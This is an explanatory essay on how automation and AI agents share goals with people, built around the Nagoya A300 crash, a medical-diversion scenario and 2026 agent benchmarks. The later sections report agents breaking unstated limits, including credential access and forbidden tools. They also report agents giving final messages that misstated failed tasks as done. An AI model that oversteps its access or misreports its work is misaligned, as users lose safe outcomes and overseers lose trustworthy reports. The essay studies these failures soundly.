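The commission found that the design allowed "two control inputs for two different objectives" at the same time, with nothing to warn the pilots of the conflict. An earlier version of the design would have sounded a warning whenever the stabilizer moved. British regulators had asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing the warning when an autopilot was flying. Two indicators and two turning wheels between the pilots showed the stabilizer's movement, but the cockpit was dark and they were not always in the pilots' view.

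Airbus already knew that pilots and autopilots could make opposing control inputs, which had happened in serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 it offered operators a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if the aircraft was above 400 feet and a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus labelled the change "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of the condition that led to the crash.

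The two pilots also failed to keep each other informed. The first officer didn't tell the captain promptly how hard the wheel was to push or that he couldn't change the mode, and the captain didn't check whether he had carried out the instruction. The commission listed these lapses among twelve causal factors, along with the design of the lever, unclear manuals and the missing modification. So the automation's different goal was one of several causes, and a better-coordinated crew might have survived it.

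### Mode confusion and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that determines the automation's goal and how it responds to a given input. Mode confusion occurs when people act as though the automation were in a different mode, or misunderstand what the current one does. The Nagoya captain repeatedly named the mode, but he and the first officer didn't understand how to leave it or what it was doing to the stabilizer. Knowing a machine's goal is therefore of limited use to people who don't know how the machine works toward that goal or how to change it.

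The A300's display could add to the confusion. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, a pilot who selected a new vertical mode during a go-around would see the words GO AROUND disappear, even though part of the go-around function stayed active until the pilot also selected a new horizontal mode. The manual didn't explain this.

When automation does something its users did not expect, human factors researchers call it an automation surprise. In 1989 Earl Wiener observed that the most advanced flight management systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues use a simulator study that Sarter and Woods published in 2000 to explain one such surprise. A pilot preparing to descend is cleared to land on a certain runway, with altitude limits at several points along the way, and enters all of this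 into the flight computer. Air traffic control then changes the runway. The pilot enters the new one and expects the altitude limits to stay, since they still apply. But the computer deletes them along with the old runway, and the only sign is that two indications vanish from the display.

Of the 18 experienced pilots in the study, four never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed too late to stop the aircraft from breaking the limits, and two recovered in time. The result shows that experience gave little protection, but a simulation built around one known trap can't show how often pilots fall into it on ordinary flights.

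This is a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown in which the pilot takes the lack of a message from the computer as confirmation that it still has the limits. A human colleague would have kept the limits, because both pilots would know that the runway change did not affect those limits.

### Six ways the goal goes astray

The designer fixes most of an automated system's goal before anyone uses it. Traditional planning software, as Klein and colleagues describe it, takes in a set of goals and produces a plan as though that plan would cover every situation. The A300's designers had decided in advance when the autopilot's goal would take precedence over the pilot's. After a modification that French authorities approved in 1988, a hard push on the wheel could disconnect the autopilot in most modes, but not during a go-around or the last part of an automatic landing. This rule may have suited crews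 who had chosen to go around, but it was dangerous for a crew who had selected go-around mode by accident. Human workers also follow rules that other people wrote, but according to research by Pritchett that Joe and colleagues cite, they keep trying to perform well in unfamiliar circumstances, which automation generally can't do.

A machine also works from different information than its operator, so it may pursue even the right goal badly. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives an example from air defence, in which an operator and a software agent are watching the same airspace. The agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify a possibly hostile one by sight, but the operator orders the friendly aircraft to fly a patrol. The operator may know that the intruder has already been targeted and expect it to be dealt with. The agent,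 without that information, could wrongly conclude from the order that the intruder is harmless. Or the operator may not have noticed the intruder, in which case the agent is right to want a closer look. The agent can't tell which of them is mistaken from the order alone, because it is the same in both cases.

Wray and colleagues count differences in perception among the most serious obstacles to common ground between people and machines. Software can often take in more of a complex scene than a person can, but the person is better at picking out what matters. The other main obstacle is how little the two have in common at the start. People rely on unwritten norms, and they refer back to how they solved a similar problem yesterday, which the systems of 2022 could not do. These rankings are informed judgments rather than measurements, based on the researchers' experience of building military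 systems, the views of other specialists and official documents. The diversion is a simple example of people and software lacking common ground, because the doctor's report reaches the pilots by voice and the planning software has no access to it.

Automation detects few of the signals by which people show their intentions. Klein and colleagues give the examples of pauses and a quickening pace, from which a colleague can tell that someone is unsure or under pressure. Joe and colleagues report that Katia Sycara and Michael Lewis considered communicating a person's intent the greatest obstacle to bringing machines into human teams. Lucy Suchman traced the problem to the limits of what a program can interpret. The program can accept and request only the types of information that its programmers provided for, so the person has to work out in advance what information to supply and in which format.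 According to NASA slides on working with robots, a robot that can't recognise what a person intends may act at the wrong moment, and the teamwork becomes slow and jittery.

At Nagoya the first officer pushed against the autopilots for about half a minute. He also apparently pressed a switch three times to adjust the stabilizer, but the switch was designed not to work while an autopilot was on. A human pilot who felt a partner pushing that hard in the opposite direction would have let go or asked what was wrong. The autopilots handled the push only as a disturbance to the flight path, and tilted the stabilizer further to correct it.

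People often predict automation wrongly because they imagine themselves in its place. Klein and colleagues warn that this habit, though useful in human teams, usually fails with machines, and the pilots who expected the flight computer to keep their altitude limits are an example. People may also expect one machine to work like another, as the Nagoya captain may have done. The commission could not establish why he kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around. He may also have believed that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, because he had flown Boeing 747s or because the A300 allowed pilots to assist the autopilot in some other phases of an approach.

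Making automation more adaptable can make it harder to predict. A simple device does the same thing every time, and people soon learn to rely on it. Software that adjusts to circumstances can handle more situations, but its users can no longer be sure what it will do in any one of them. Sycara and Lewis likewise noted that people find automation harder to monitor and evaluate as it becomes more flexible and autonomous. If the software also adapts to its user's habits, the user may become reluctant to change them for fear of confusing matters further. The stall protection at Nagoya followed a fixed rule and was not adaptive in this way, but it shows how automation that acts without a command from the crew can cause harm. Adding power is normally a sound response to an approaching stall, but with the stabilizer tilted nose-up, it made the crew's problem worse and left them less time to solve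 it.

Klein and colleagues describe a partial remedy: let people set explicit limits on what a program may do, and enforce those limits from outside the program. This makes the program more predictable in the respects people care about most, while it can still adapt in others. However, some researchers were already working on systems that would adjust these limits automatically, which would make the limits themselves harder to predict.

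Finally, automation has no stake in the result. Joe and colleagues write that people can give a machine the authority to act but always keep the responsibility themselves, and that automation is not "concerned" about the consequences of its actions. It therefore lacks the motive that can lead a first officer to check things nobody assigned to him.

### Which of these reasons better engineering can remove

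Fixed goals, missing information and unread signals are engineering problems. Designers can let people specify more of the goal, connect new sources of data, and build systems that interpret ordinary speech, as language models now do. This work is difficult, but neither the 2004 paper nor the 2014 paper shows that it is impossible, and both predict some progress.

Users' poor predictions of what automation will do are harder to remove because they depend on people as well as machines. A system that converses like a colleague may encourage users to predict its behavior by imagining themselves in its place, even where it works quite differently. The conflict between adaptability and predictability looks less permanent. People are highly adaptable, but colleagues can still predict one another well enough to fly an aircraft together because they know one another's goals and say when they are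 changing plans. A machine that did both could adapt a great deal and still be predictable to its users.

William Clancey made the strongest claims about commitment and responsibility in 2004. According to Klein and colleagues' summary, he held that the joint work of people and software was too shallow to count as collaboration because the software's goals were artificial constructions. He argued that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project and not merely a task, so software should be called an assistant. Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with his view but kept the language of teamwork because they thought it would help designers build systems that caused fewer surprises.

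Even if Clancey is right about consciousness and Joe and colleagues are right about responsibility, it doesn't follow that automation can't share an understanding of a goal. Sharing an understanding requires matching pictures of the goal, reliance and repair. The pictures can match without any commitment to the goal. For example, a program that ranked airports by their distance from a cardiac unit would match the pilots' main priority whether or not it cared about the passenger.

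Correcting a mismatch doesn't seem to require a sense of responsibility either. The software agents that notified one another of failures followed a formal model to do part of what Levesque and colleagues ask of a committed partner. The modification that Airbus offered in 1993 was even simpler. It would have used a hard push on the wheel as a sign that the pilot had a different goal, and a force threshold would have been enough to make the autopilot hand over control. Yielding in this way is one small part of the Basic Compact.

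The argument from commitment has some force when it comes to reliance. People rely on a colleague for things nobody thought to list, partly because the colleague also wants the work to succeed. With a machine that has no stake, they need other grounds, such as tests and a record of past performance. These are good grounds in situations like those already tested, but weaker in ones nobody foresaw, where a shared goal is most useful. Having a stake doesn't guarantee that people will keep each other informed, however. Both Nagoya pilots had their lives at stake, and the first officer still didn't say in time that he couldn't change the mode. It also isn't obvious that a stake is necessary. Researchers can test whether a system notices problems outside its assigned task without first settling whether it cares.

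The captain should have the final say on the diversion because she will have to answer for it if it goes wrong, even if the planning software understood the diversion's purpose perfectly. She therefore needs to be able to find out why the software recommends one airport and to choose another.

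## How far AI agents have narrowed the gap

Suppose the crew with the ill passenger had an AI agent instead of the old planning software. The captain could tell it, "A passenger may be having a heart attack. Find the airport that gets us to a cardiac unit soonest, fuel and runway permitting." The agent could look up the hospitals near each airport, rank the airports by time to treatment and explain the ranking. The test would be harder if the captain said only, "Find us somewhere to divert," because the agent would have to detect that the request didn't give the reason for the diversion, and ask for it.

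### Limits that have lapsed, and some that haven't

Programs can now accept types of information their programmers didn't provide for, so Lucy Suchman's objection that they can't is out of date. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that operate a web browser. The 74 tasks included ordering food, sending emails and gathering information from live websites. With precise instructions, the agents met 69 percent of the requirements on average. The same general-purpose models handled all of these sites, so automation is also no longer confined to the conditions its designers planned for.

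The agents did worse with everyday language. Li and colleagues had another language model play 44 users, such as retired people and managers with a deadline, who each phrased the request in their own words. The agents then met 44 percent of the requirements.

Machines can now also refer back to earlier work, which Wray and colleagues said in 2022 that machines could not do. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. To make room during long jobs, earlier agents summarised what they had done, and could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that can keep these details in notes when it works in Codex, the company's coding agent.

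Wiener's airline pilots wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An AI agent can answer all three questions in a sentence, though the answer may be wrong. Lou, Lu and colleagues warn in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) that a coherent explanation can hide how little evidence supports it. A fluent but mistaken explanation could leave pilots confident where the flight computer, which explained nothing, left them puzzled.

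The automation has probably become harder to predict. As Lou and colleagues point out, a company can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored memories between sessions, so the agent may behave differently without its users knowing why. Agents that communicate through typed text also miss the pauses and changes of pace by which a colleague can tell that someone is unsure. Agents still bear none of the consequences if the work goes wrong.

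### Early chatbots rarely checked

To establish common ground, partners have to understand each other's sentences and also check that they have understood. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models do this checking. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person, the expert, was supporting, teaching or trying to persuade another. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message, so that the model and the expert were responding to the same conversation. They then used GPT-4 to identify the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements in both sets of messages.

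The model's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the experts' to contain one of these grounding acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28 percent of their turns and the model in 11 percent. People asked for clarification in 3 percent of turns, and the model never did.

Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the gap to training. Training a model on example answers didn't increase its grounding acts. A later stage, in which the model learns which answers people prefer, reduced them, perhaps because people would rather get an answer than be asked a question. With a prompt designed to correct the problem, the share of turns with follow-up questions rose to 42 percent, well above the human rate, but the model and the human supporters still largely disagreed about when to ask.

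A second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns, while users did so in 6 percent. The study also analysed conversations in which a person played the assistant. That person also asked for clarification in 2 percent of turns, but users corrected or restated their requests in about 7 percent of turns, compared with about 23 percent when the assistant was a language model. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking rarely isn't a fault in itself, since an assistant that understands most requests has less to ask about.

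The researchers built a test of 1,740 opening requests from the same logs. Some were clear, and others had led to further explanation or follow-up questions from the original user. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, correctly answered without asking a question in 96 percent of the clear cases. In the other cases they asked the right kind of question only 2 percent of the time, which is very low even though the scoring is strict. For example, the test treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but many people would be happy with a direct answer.

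Some later models ask much more. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 300 sessions of office tasks in which the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 also asked more specific questions than Claude, such as which quarter's data to use. Yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 percent of sessions and Claude in 11 percent, so how often a model asks is a poor guide to how well it will do the work.

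### A puzzle that takes two

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle from research on human pairs to test whether two partners end up understanding each other, which counting questions doesn't show. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, can't see the target and has 24 pieces, many of them alike. The Helper has to describe the right pieces and where they go. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four more. The same pieces return in new arrangements, so a pair that has agreed to call one of them "the spiral" can reuse the name instead of describing the piece again.

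Forty people each did the puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typed chat, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress. The researchers recorded whether each finished pattern matched the target, how many words and turns the pair used, and what each partner called the pieces. Another language model labelled the messages as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the partner had said.

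Pairs matched the target more often when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, as human pairs had in earlier research. In other ways they differed from human pairs:

- They did not become more accurate over the four puzzles.
- Human pairs without a shared view usually make up for it by talking and checking more. These pairs used about as many words with a shared view as without one, and they asked for clarification and repaired misunderstandings less often when they had no shared view.
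- People did much of the adapting. They adopted the code numbers that the model used for the pieces, such as "ID16", while the model went on repeating long descriptions.

The chat logs help explain the lack of checking. In one exchange, a person asked whether a piece was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece, although it could have asked the person to describe the board. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. Human Workers with a shared view asked for clarification at first and less often later. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people gave up because the model didn't build on their questions.

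Poelitz and colleagues stress that their results apply only to GPT-4.1, which newer models had already surpassed. The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view, and it compared them with human pairs from earlier studies, who hadn't used the same chat window. Its lasting value is probably its method, which other researchers can repeat with current models.

### When the instructions leave something out

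Other researchers give agents practical work and withhold part of the goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six in which the result, the background information or the limits are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools and information. The table gives the averages for the complete version and for the three with something missing.

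| What the instructions left out | Finished the work | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The result wanted | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In the test, agents almost always respected limits stated in their instructions. When the instructions omitted the limits, the agents completed the task just as often but nearly always broke at least one limit. The test's design partly explains these violations, since the agents couldn't knowingly follow rules they hadn't been given, and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. But some of the limits concerned things like access to credentials, which a careful new employee would ask about.

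When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in only 9 to 11 percent of runs in three of the harnesses (the software around the model) and in 27 percent of runs in the fourth. How often they asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so people who want an agent that asks should consider the harness as well as the model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of full answers by substituting the results of runs with complete instructions. When the instructions omitted the desired result, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When the instructions omitted the limits, the rate would have risen only from 0 to 3.2 percent, because agents so rarely asked in those runs. They probably asked less often because an agent can keep working without knowing a limit, but gets stuck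 when it doesn't know what to produce.

The agents were also inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the highest average success rate with incomplete instructions, succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40 percent of cases, but all three times in only 11 percent. A user who saw one run succeed would have had little basis for predicting whether the next one would.

Klein and colleagues observed that human teams check more when the stakes are higher. Coding agents seem to do this much less. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, on 69 families of tasks in running computer systems. When agents acted on the wrong system, it was mainly because the instruction had left the target unclear. Cues about how far a mistake's damage could spread only weakly affected their behaviour.

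Agents can also succeed by chance, without having understood the request. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), users made ambiguous requests for an item on a website, and the agents could ask which one they meant. Four models ended with the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78 successes, the agent chose while at least two different items still fitted the request. In only three successes, the agent had first received an answer that made clear which item the user meant. An ordinary score would count all 78 requests as understood.

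Making agents ask more questions doesn't necessarily help. In the study by Li and colleagues, agents could ask the simulated user up to five questions, but only 24 percent of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on requests in users' own words barely changed, from 43.4 to 42.1 percent. On tasks where it already had precise instructions, such as sending an email, its score fell from 58 to 47 percent because the simulated user responded by adding new constraints. Training may work better than a blanket rule. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 86 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases.

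### How often agents ask in real use

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, according to captions reproduced by MarketNews. The software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. The Decoder reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10 percent of the agent's steps. Claude asked for clarification far more often than the 2 percent rate in the earlier chat logs, although a turn in a long coding job is quite different from a turn in a chat.

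Claude usually stopped for reasons other than a vague goal. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21 percent and to clarify a vague request in 13 percent. Offering a choice can still reveal a user's priorities, for instance if one approach is quicker and the other safer. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32 percent) was to supply missing technical context, a gap the person had noticed first. The figures don't measure how often neither of them noticed a gap.

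*Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that answering an agent's questions may also make people feel understood, and so less inclined to check its work, even when errors remain. If so, a captain who has just answered two sensible questions about the passenger might look less closely at the airport the agent picks.

### Reporting trouble

An agent could ask excellent questions at the start and still not report that it later found the hospital's emergency department closed. Levesque and colleagues built a duty to report such things into their definition of a shared goal, and it needs its own test because counting questions doesn't measure it. For example, an agent that couldn't open the list of cardiac units might rank the airports by distance without mentioning the missing list, and the captain would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

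Li and colleagues found that some browser agents gave misleading reports. Among the runs that scored lower with a user's own wording than with the precise instructions, the agent's final message did not match what had happened in 45 percent of runs on information tasks and 26 percent of runs on tasks that required an action. Simulated users at first believed that 56 percent of all failed action tasks were done. The share fell to 27 percent after they saw what had changed on the website.

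In some of the lower-scoring action runs, users had asked for a draft or a chance to review before the agent sent anything. An agent that stopped there did what the user wanted, but the scoring program counted the task as a failure. In the other lower-scoring action runs, users believed the task was done in 55 percent of runs with a misleading final message and 41 percent of runs without one.

### Missing context or missing checks?

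One explanation for these results is that agents now mostly lack context, which better tools can supply. Three findings support this. In AM-Bench, agents that knew the limits kept to them in almost every run. In the puzzle study, a picture of the partner's progress led to more correct patterns. Some people also interrupted Claude to give it technical details. If this explanation is right, an agent with access to the doctor's report, the hospital lists and the crew's conversation would share most of the pilots' goal.

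The other explanation is that agents write like attentive colleagues but don't do the checking that such colleagues do. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that fluent contributions may lack the clarification and acknowledgement partners use to confirm they understand each other. They also argue that access to the same information does not guarantee a shared basis for action. Lou and colleagues add that people can share an awareness of the situation with an agent and still lose effective oversight of the work.

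Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each user's profile, which should have closed the gap if missing context were the whole problem. Its score fell by about 3 percentage points on information tasks and rose by about 3 on action tasks, and the rise could easily have been chance. This is a weak test, because a profile covers things like age, income and reading habits, and may not contain the requirement that the user forgot to mention.

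Li and colleagues analyzed where agents lost points. Only 17 percent of the lower-scoring runs lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60 percent, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. More context about the user's wishes would not have been enough in those runs. The agent may have failed to check its understanding, or it may have understood the request and then made a mistake on the website. Li and colleagues think the main difficulty is keeping to what the user said over a long series of actions.

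The explanations are easier to separate when agents can get the missing context by asking for it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models received damaged task descriptions and could get the full original by asking about the missing requirement. Some of the agents that failed went ahead without asking, for instance by choosing a box without knowing the sorting rule. The successful guesses in *EgoUseBench* also show agents acting without asking. Since the agents in these cases could have obtained the context, a lack of context can't be the whole explanation.

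Each explanation therefore seems right about a different part of the goal. Agents now mostly follow stated limits, so tools that pass on more of what people know should help a good deal. Agents are much less reliable at noticing that something important is missing, and better tools won't fully solve that, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

Training can make agents better at judging when to ask, so the results don't show that they are incapable of checking. It is less clear whether trained agents have anything like the commitment people expect from a colleague, who will also raise problems that no training or instruction covered. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a job with an obstacle of a kind it has never had instructions about, letting it finish the rest, and seeing whether its report mentions the obstacle.

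## Deciding which parts of the goal the automation must hold

AI agents mostly keep to the limits people give them but often fail to notice that something is missing. A designer therefore has to work out which parts of the goal the automation needs before choosing how to convey them. Automation rarely needs the whole goal. It needs the result, purpose, priorities or limits only if leaving them out would change a decision it makes.

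In the diversion, software that only works out which airports are within reach needs the limits, such as fuel and runway length. If it also ranks those airports, it needs the crew's priorities, but "sort by time to a cardiac unit" is enough without the reason. It needs the purpose of the diversion once it has to update its advice on its own. If the doctor decides that the passenger only had a panic attack, software without the purpose will keep ranking airports by time to a cardiac unit.

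The automation doesn't have to resolve every question about the goal. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, note that an organisation sets the overall objectives of the teams within it. They suggest that a team with machine members should consider its immediate goals within that hierarchy and not try to evaluate goals broadly. The planning software needs only the order of priorities that follows from the airline's policy and the captain's decision, so it doesn't have to work out how much the airline should spend to get a sick passenger to hospital.

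### Function allocation and what it leaves out

Engineers usually begin with tasks. During function allocation, a stage in designing a complex system, they divide the system's functions among people and machines. The best-known aid is Fitts' List, from the 1950s, which describes what each does better than the other. Designers have used it to assign functions directly, though many human factors specialists think this is a misuse.

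*Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) describes a more detailed method that Pulliam and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. An analyst estimates how well a machine and a person would each perform a function, and plots the two estimates against each other. If only one would perform acceptably, that one gets the function. If neither would, the designers should rethink the function. If both would, the function normally goes to whichever is clearly better. If they are about equal, the designers can consider cost, workers' preferences and experience with proven designs. The designers then treat the whole allocation as a hypothesis and revise it until it passes their tests.

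This method would assign the fuel calculations and the ranking to the software, and the conversation with the doctor to the pilots. Each would do the work it does best, but the software could still recommend the town with only a clinic, because the method has no step for including the doctor's report in the ranking.

Joe and colleagues object that most allocation methods rate people and machines individually, although allocation is meant to make them work well as a team. Analysts may overestimate a group of people. For example, they may assign a diagnosis to two operators without considering that a novice and an expert can read the same instruments and picture the plant differently. They may also assign a function jointly to people and automation without allowing for how poorly each can anticipate the other. The designers may not discover the problem until the plant starts up, because their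 tests didn't cover teamwork.

The objection rests on examples rather than measurements, and Joe and colleagues call for a new approach without supplying one. Allocation is also still necessary, since somebody or something has to do each task. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), written for aviation designers without human factors training, keeps allocation as the second of three phases, after an analysis of the existing tasks and before an assessment of the new design's risks.

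### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives a procedure for the part that allocation leaves out. It starts from interdependence, the relationships through which people and machines manage their need for one another. A dependency is hard if the work can't proceed without help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. It is soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

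Their procedure has six steps:

1. Break the job into tasks, and list the knowledge, skills, information and resources that each task requires.
2. List the possible ways to divide the roles. Each alternative has one performer for a task, and the other team members are its supporters.
3. Rate the performer. Green means that it can do the task, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the ability but not enough, and red that it has none.
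4. Rate the supporters with the same colours, which have different meanings here. Green means that their help could make the work more efficient, yellow that it could make it more reliable, orange that the performer needs it, and red that they can't help.
5. Choose which of these dependencies to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build the mechanisms that meet those requirements, and then check the table again, since a new mechanism can create or remove other dependencies.

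Johnson and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive over one. A person could judge better but had to see the obstacle, so the design needed a way to show it. The person's judgment also had to change what the robot did, and the robot had to ask predictably before continuing. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

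The table below applies the procedure to the diversion, with the planning software as performer and the pilots as supporters.

| Task | Software as performer | Pilots as supporters | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate fuel and flying time to each airport | Green | Red: they can't improve on it in the time available | The pilots can see the results |
| Judge whether the weather will hold | Yellow: forecasts can be wrong | Yellow: they can ask crews flying ahead | The pilots can see which forecast the software used, and correct it |
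| Find out which hospitals can treat a heart attack now | Red: it has no hospital data | The pilots take over the task, by radio | The pilots can enter what they learn |
| Rank the airports | Orange: it ranks quickly, but only by fuel and delay | Orange: they must supply the priority | The pilots can see the criteria and change them |
| Keep checking that the choice still makes sense | Orange: it follows weather and runways only | Orange: they hear from the doctor and the hospital | The pilots know which changes the software will report, and can tell it about the others |

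The first two tasks require only the limits. Ranking requires the priority, which the old software could not accept. The last task requires the purpose, but the designer can choose whether the software or the pilots keep track of it. Leaving it to the pilots is cheaper but adds to their work at a busy time. If the software keeps track of it, the software needs both the purpose and updates on the hospital and the passenger, because the purpose is useless without information about relevant changes.

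A second version of the table would make the pilots the performers and the software their supporter. The pilots could rank five airports by hand, and the software could speed this up by supplying flying times. When neither party is fully reliable, Johnson and colleagues recommend supporting more than one arrangement, so that if one party fails at the task, the other can try it.

Help also creates new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who needs a guide dog to navigate, and so also needs to control where the dog goes. Similarly, once the software relies on the pilots for hospital news, the pilots need to know when the software's information is out of date.

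The main test of the method was a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which used coactive design, won with 52 of 60 points; the runner-up had 39. It is unclear how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in skill and software, but the team was able to use it under pressure, with nine months to prepare. The winners saved time by leaving some work to the operator, such as recognising the hose, which the operator could do more reliably than any program they might have written.

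### Working agreements

The table lists what the parties need from each other, but not what the automation may do without asking. To specify this, researchers on human-automation teams have proposed working agreements. A working agreement sets out the goals, procedures and responsibilities for a given situation in advance, so that the crew can put them all into effect quickly. Shively and colleagues compare such agreements to pilots' standard operating procedures.

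An agreement can make responsibility depend on conditions. In one of their examples, the automation may follow a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, when it must alert the pilot and check whether to continue. An agreement for the diversion might read as follows, with thresholds that each airline would have to set.

| Part of the agreement | Terms for a medical diversion |
|---|---|
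| Result | The passenger reaches a cardiac unit |
| Purpose | Early treatment of a suspected heart attack |
| Priorities | Time to treatment first, then delay, then fuel cost |
| Limits | The usual fuel reserve, runway and weather rules |
| The software acts alone | It updates times and fuel, and makes small route changes that save time and stay within the air traffic clearance |
| The software asks | It asks before changing the destination, and when it has no current information about a hospital |
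| The software alerts | It alerts the pilots if the chosen airport or hospital becomes unavailable, or if another airport would save at least ten minutes |
| The pilots | They choose the airport, report changes in the passenger's condition, and can cancel the agreement with one command |
| The agreement ends | When an ambulance crew takes over, or when the captain says that the emergency is over |

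The ten-minute threshold is there because software can recalculate constantly. Shively and colleagues warn that without such a limit, the software could propose a new route whenever the wind shifted slightly. They also suggest letting the automation make small changes without the pilots having to approve each one.

A team can fill in the agreement in stages. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, distinguish between what a team settles at design time, before a mission and during it. In the diversion example, the designer would build in the limits and the types of alert, the airline would set thresholds before the flight, and the captain would confirm the purpose and priorities when the passenger falls ill. Shively and colleagues propose defining agreements in a briefing interface. The flight plan is already digital, but other things a crew discusses in its briefing may be harder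 to pass on to the automation.

Under an agreement, the automation can also take over work when the pilots are overloaded. But if the software detects the overload itself, the pilots may not realise that their tasks have changed, and an alert could distract them when they are busiest. Shively and colleagues suggest having the pilots trigger the change with a button, a dial or a spoken command, so that they choose when it happens and stay aware of who is doing what.

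Agreements of this kind are still a design proposal, and Shively and colleagues don't report testing one. The experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that current AI agents would follow the limits well but be much less dependable about asking. An agreement also covers only the situations its writers thought of. An airline could easily add "ask about anything else that might matter", but it would need to test whether the agent does so.

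### Teammate or tool?

Shively and colleagues write that automation "can and should be treated as a teammate". They argue that modern automation can suggest courses of action and monitor both the crew and the environment, but still fails badly outside the conditions it was built for, so people and machines should back each other up, as pilots do. They use what pilots learn about working together to identify three abilities that automation typically lacked at the time: evaluating a pilot's suggestion, giving reasons for its own, and comparing the two. In the diversion, these abilities would let the first officer propose the hospital airport and see its predicted fuel use and arrival time beside those of the software's choice.

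Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replies to Johnson and colleagues that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks this language continues designers' old mistake of believing that more automation means less human control. They came to believe this after Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation in 1978, from full human control to full computer control. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. Surgeons who operate with a robot, for instance, use a great deal of automation and have finer control than they would by hand. He argues that designers who stop thinking of computers as partners will make better use of what computers do differently from people, and that when people are clearly responsible, designers are led to support their ability to improvise.

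A different objection, from research on human teams, is that a robot without humanlike mental models or a sense of self may prove untrustworthy, and people may then reject it as a teammate. This is a good reason not to give automation a personality that raises expectations it can't meet, but, like Clancey's argument about consciousness, it is a weaker reason to stop designing for shared goals.

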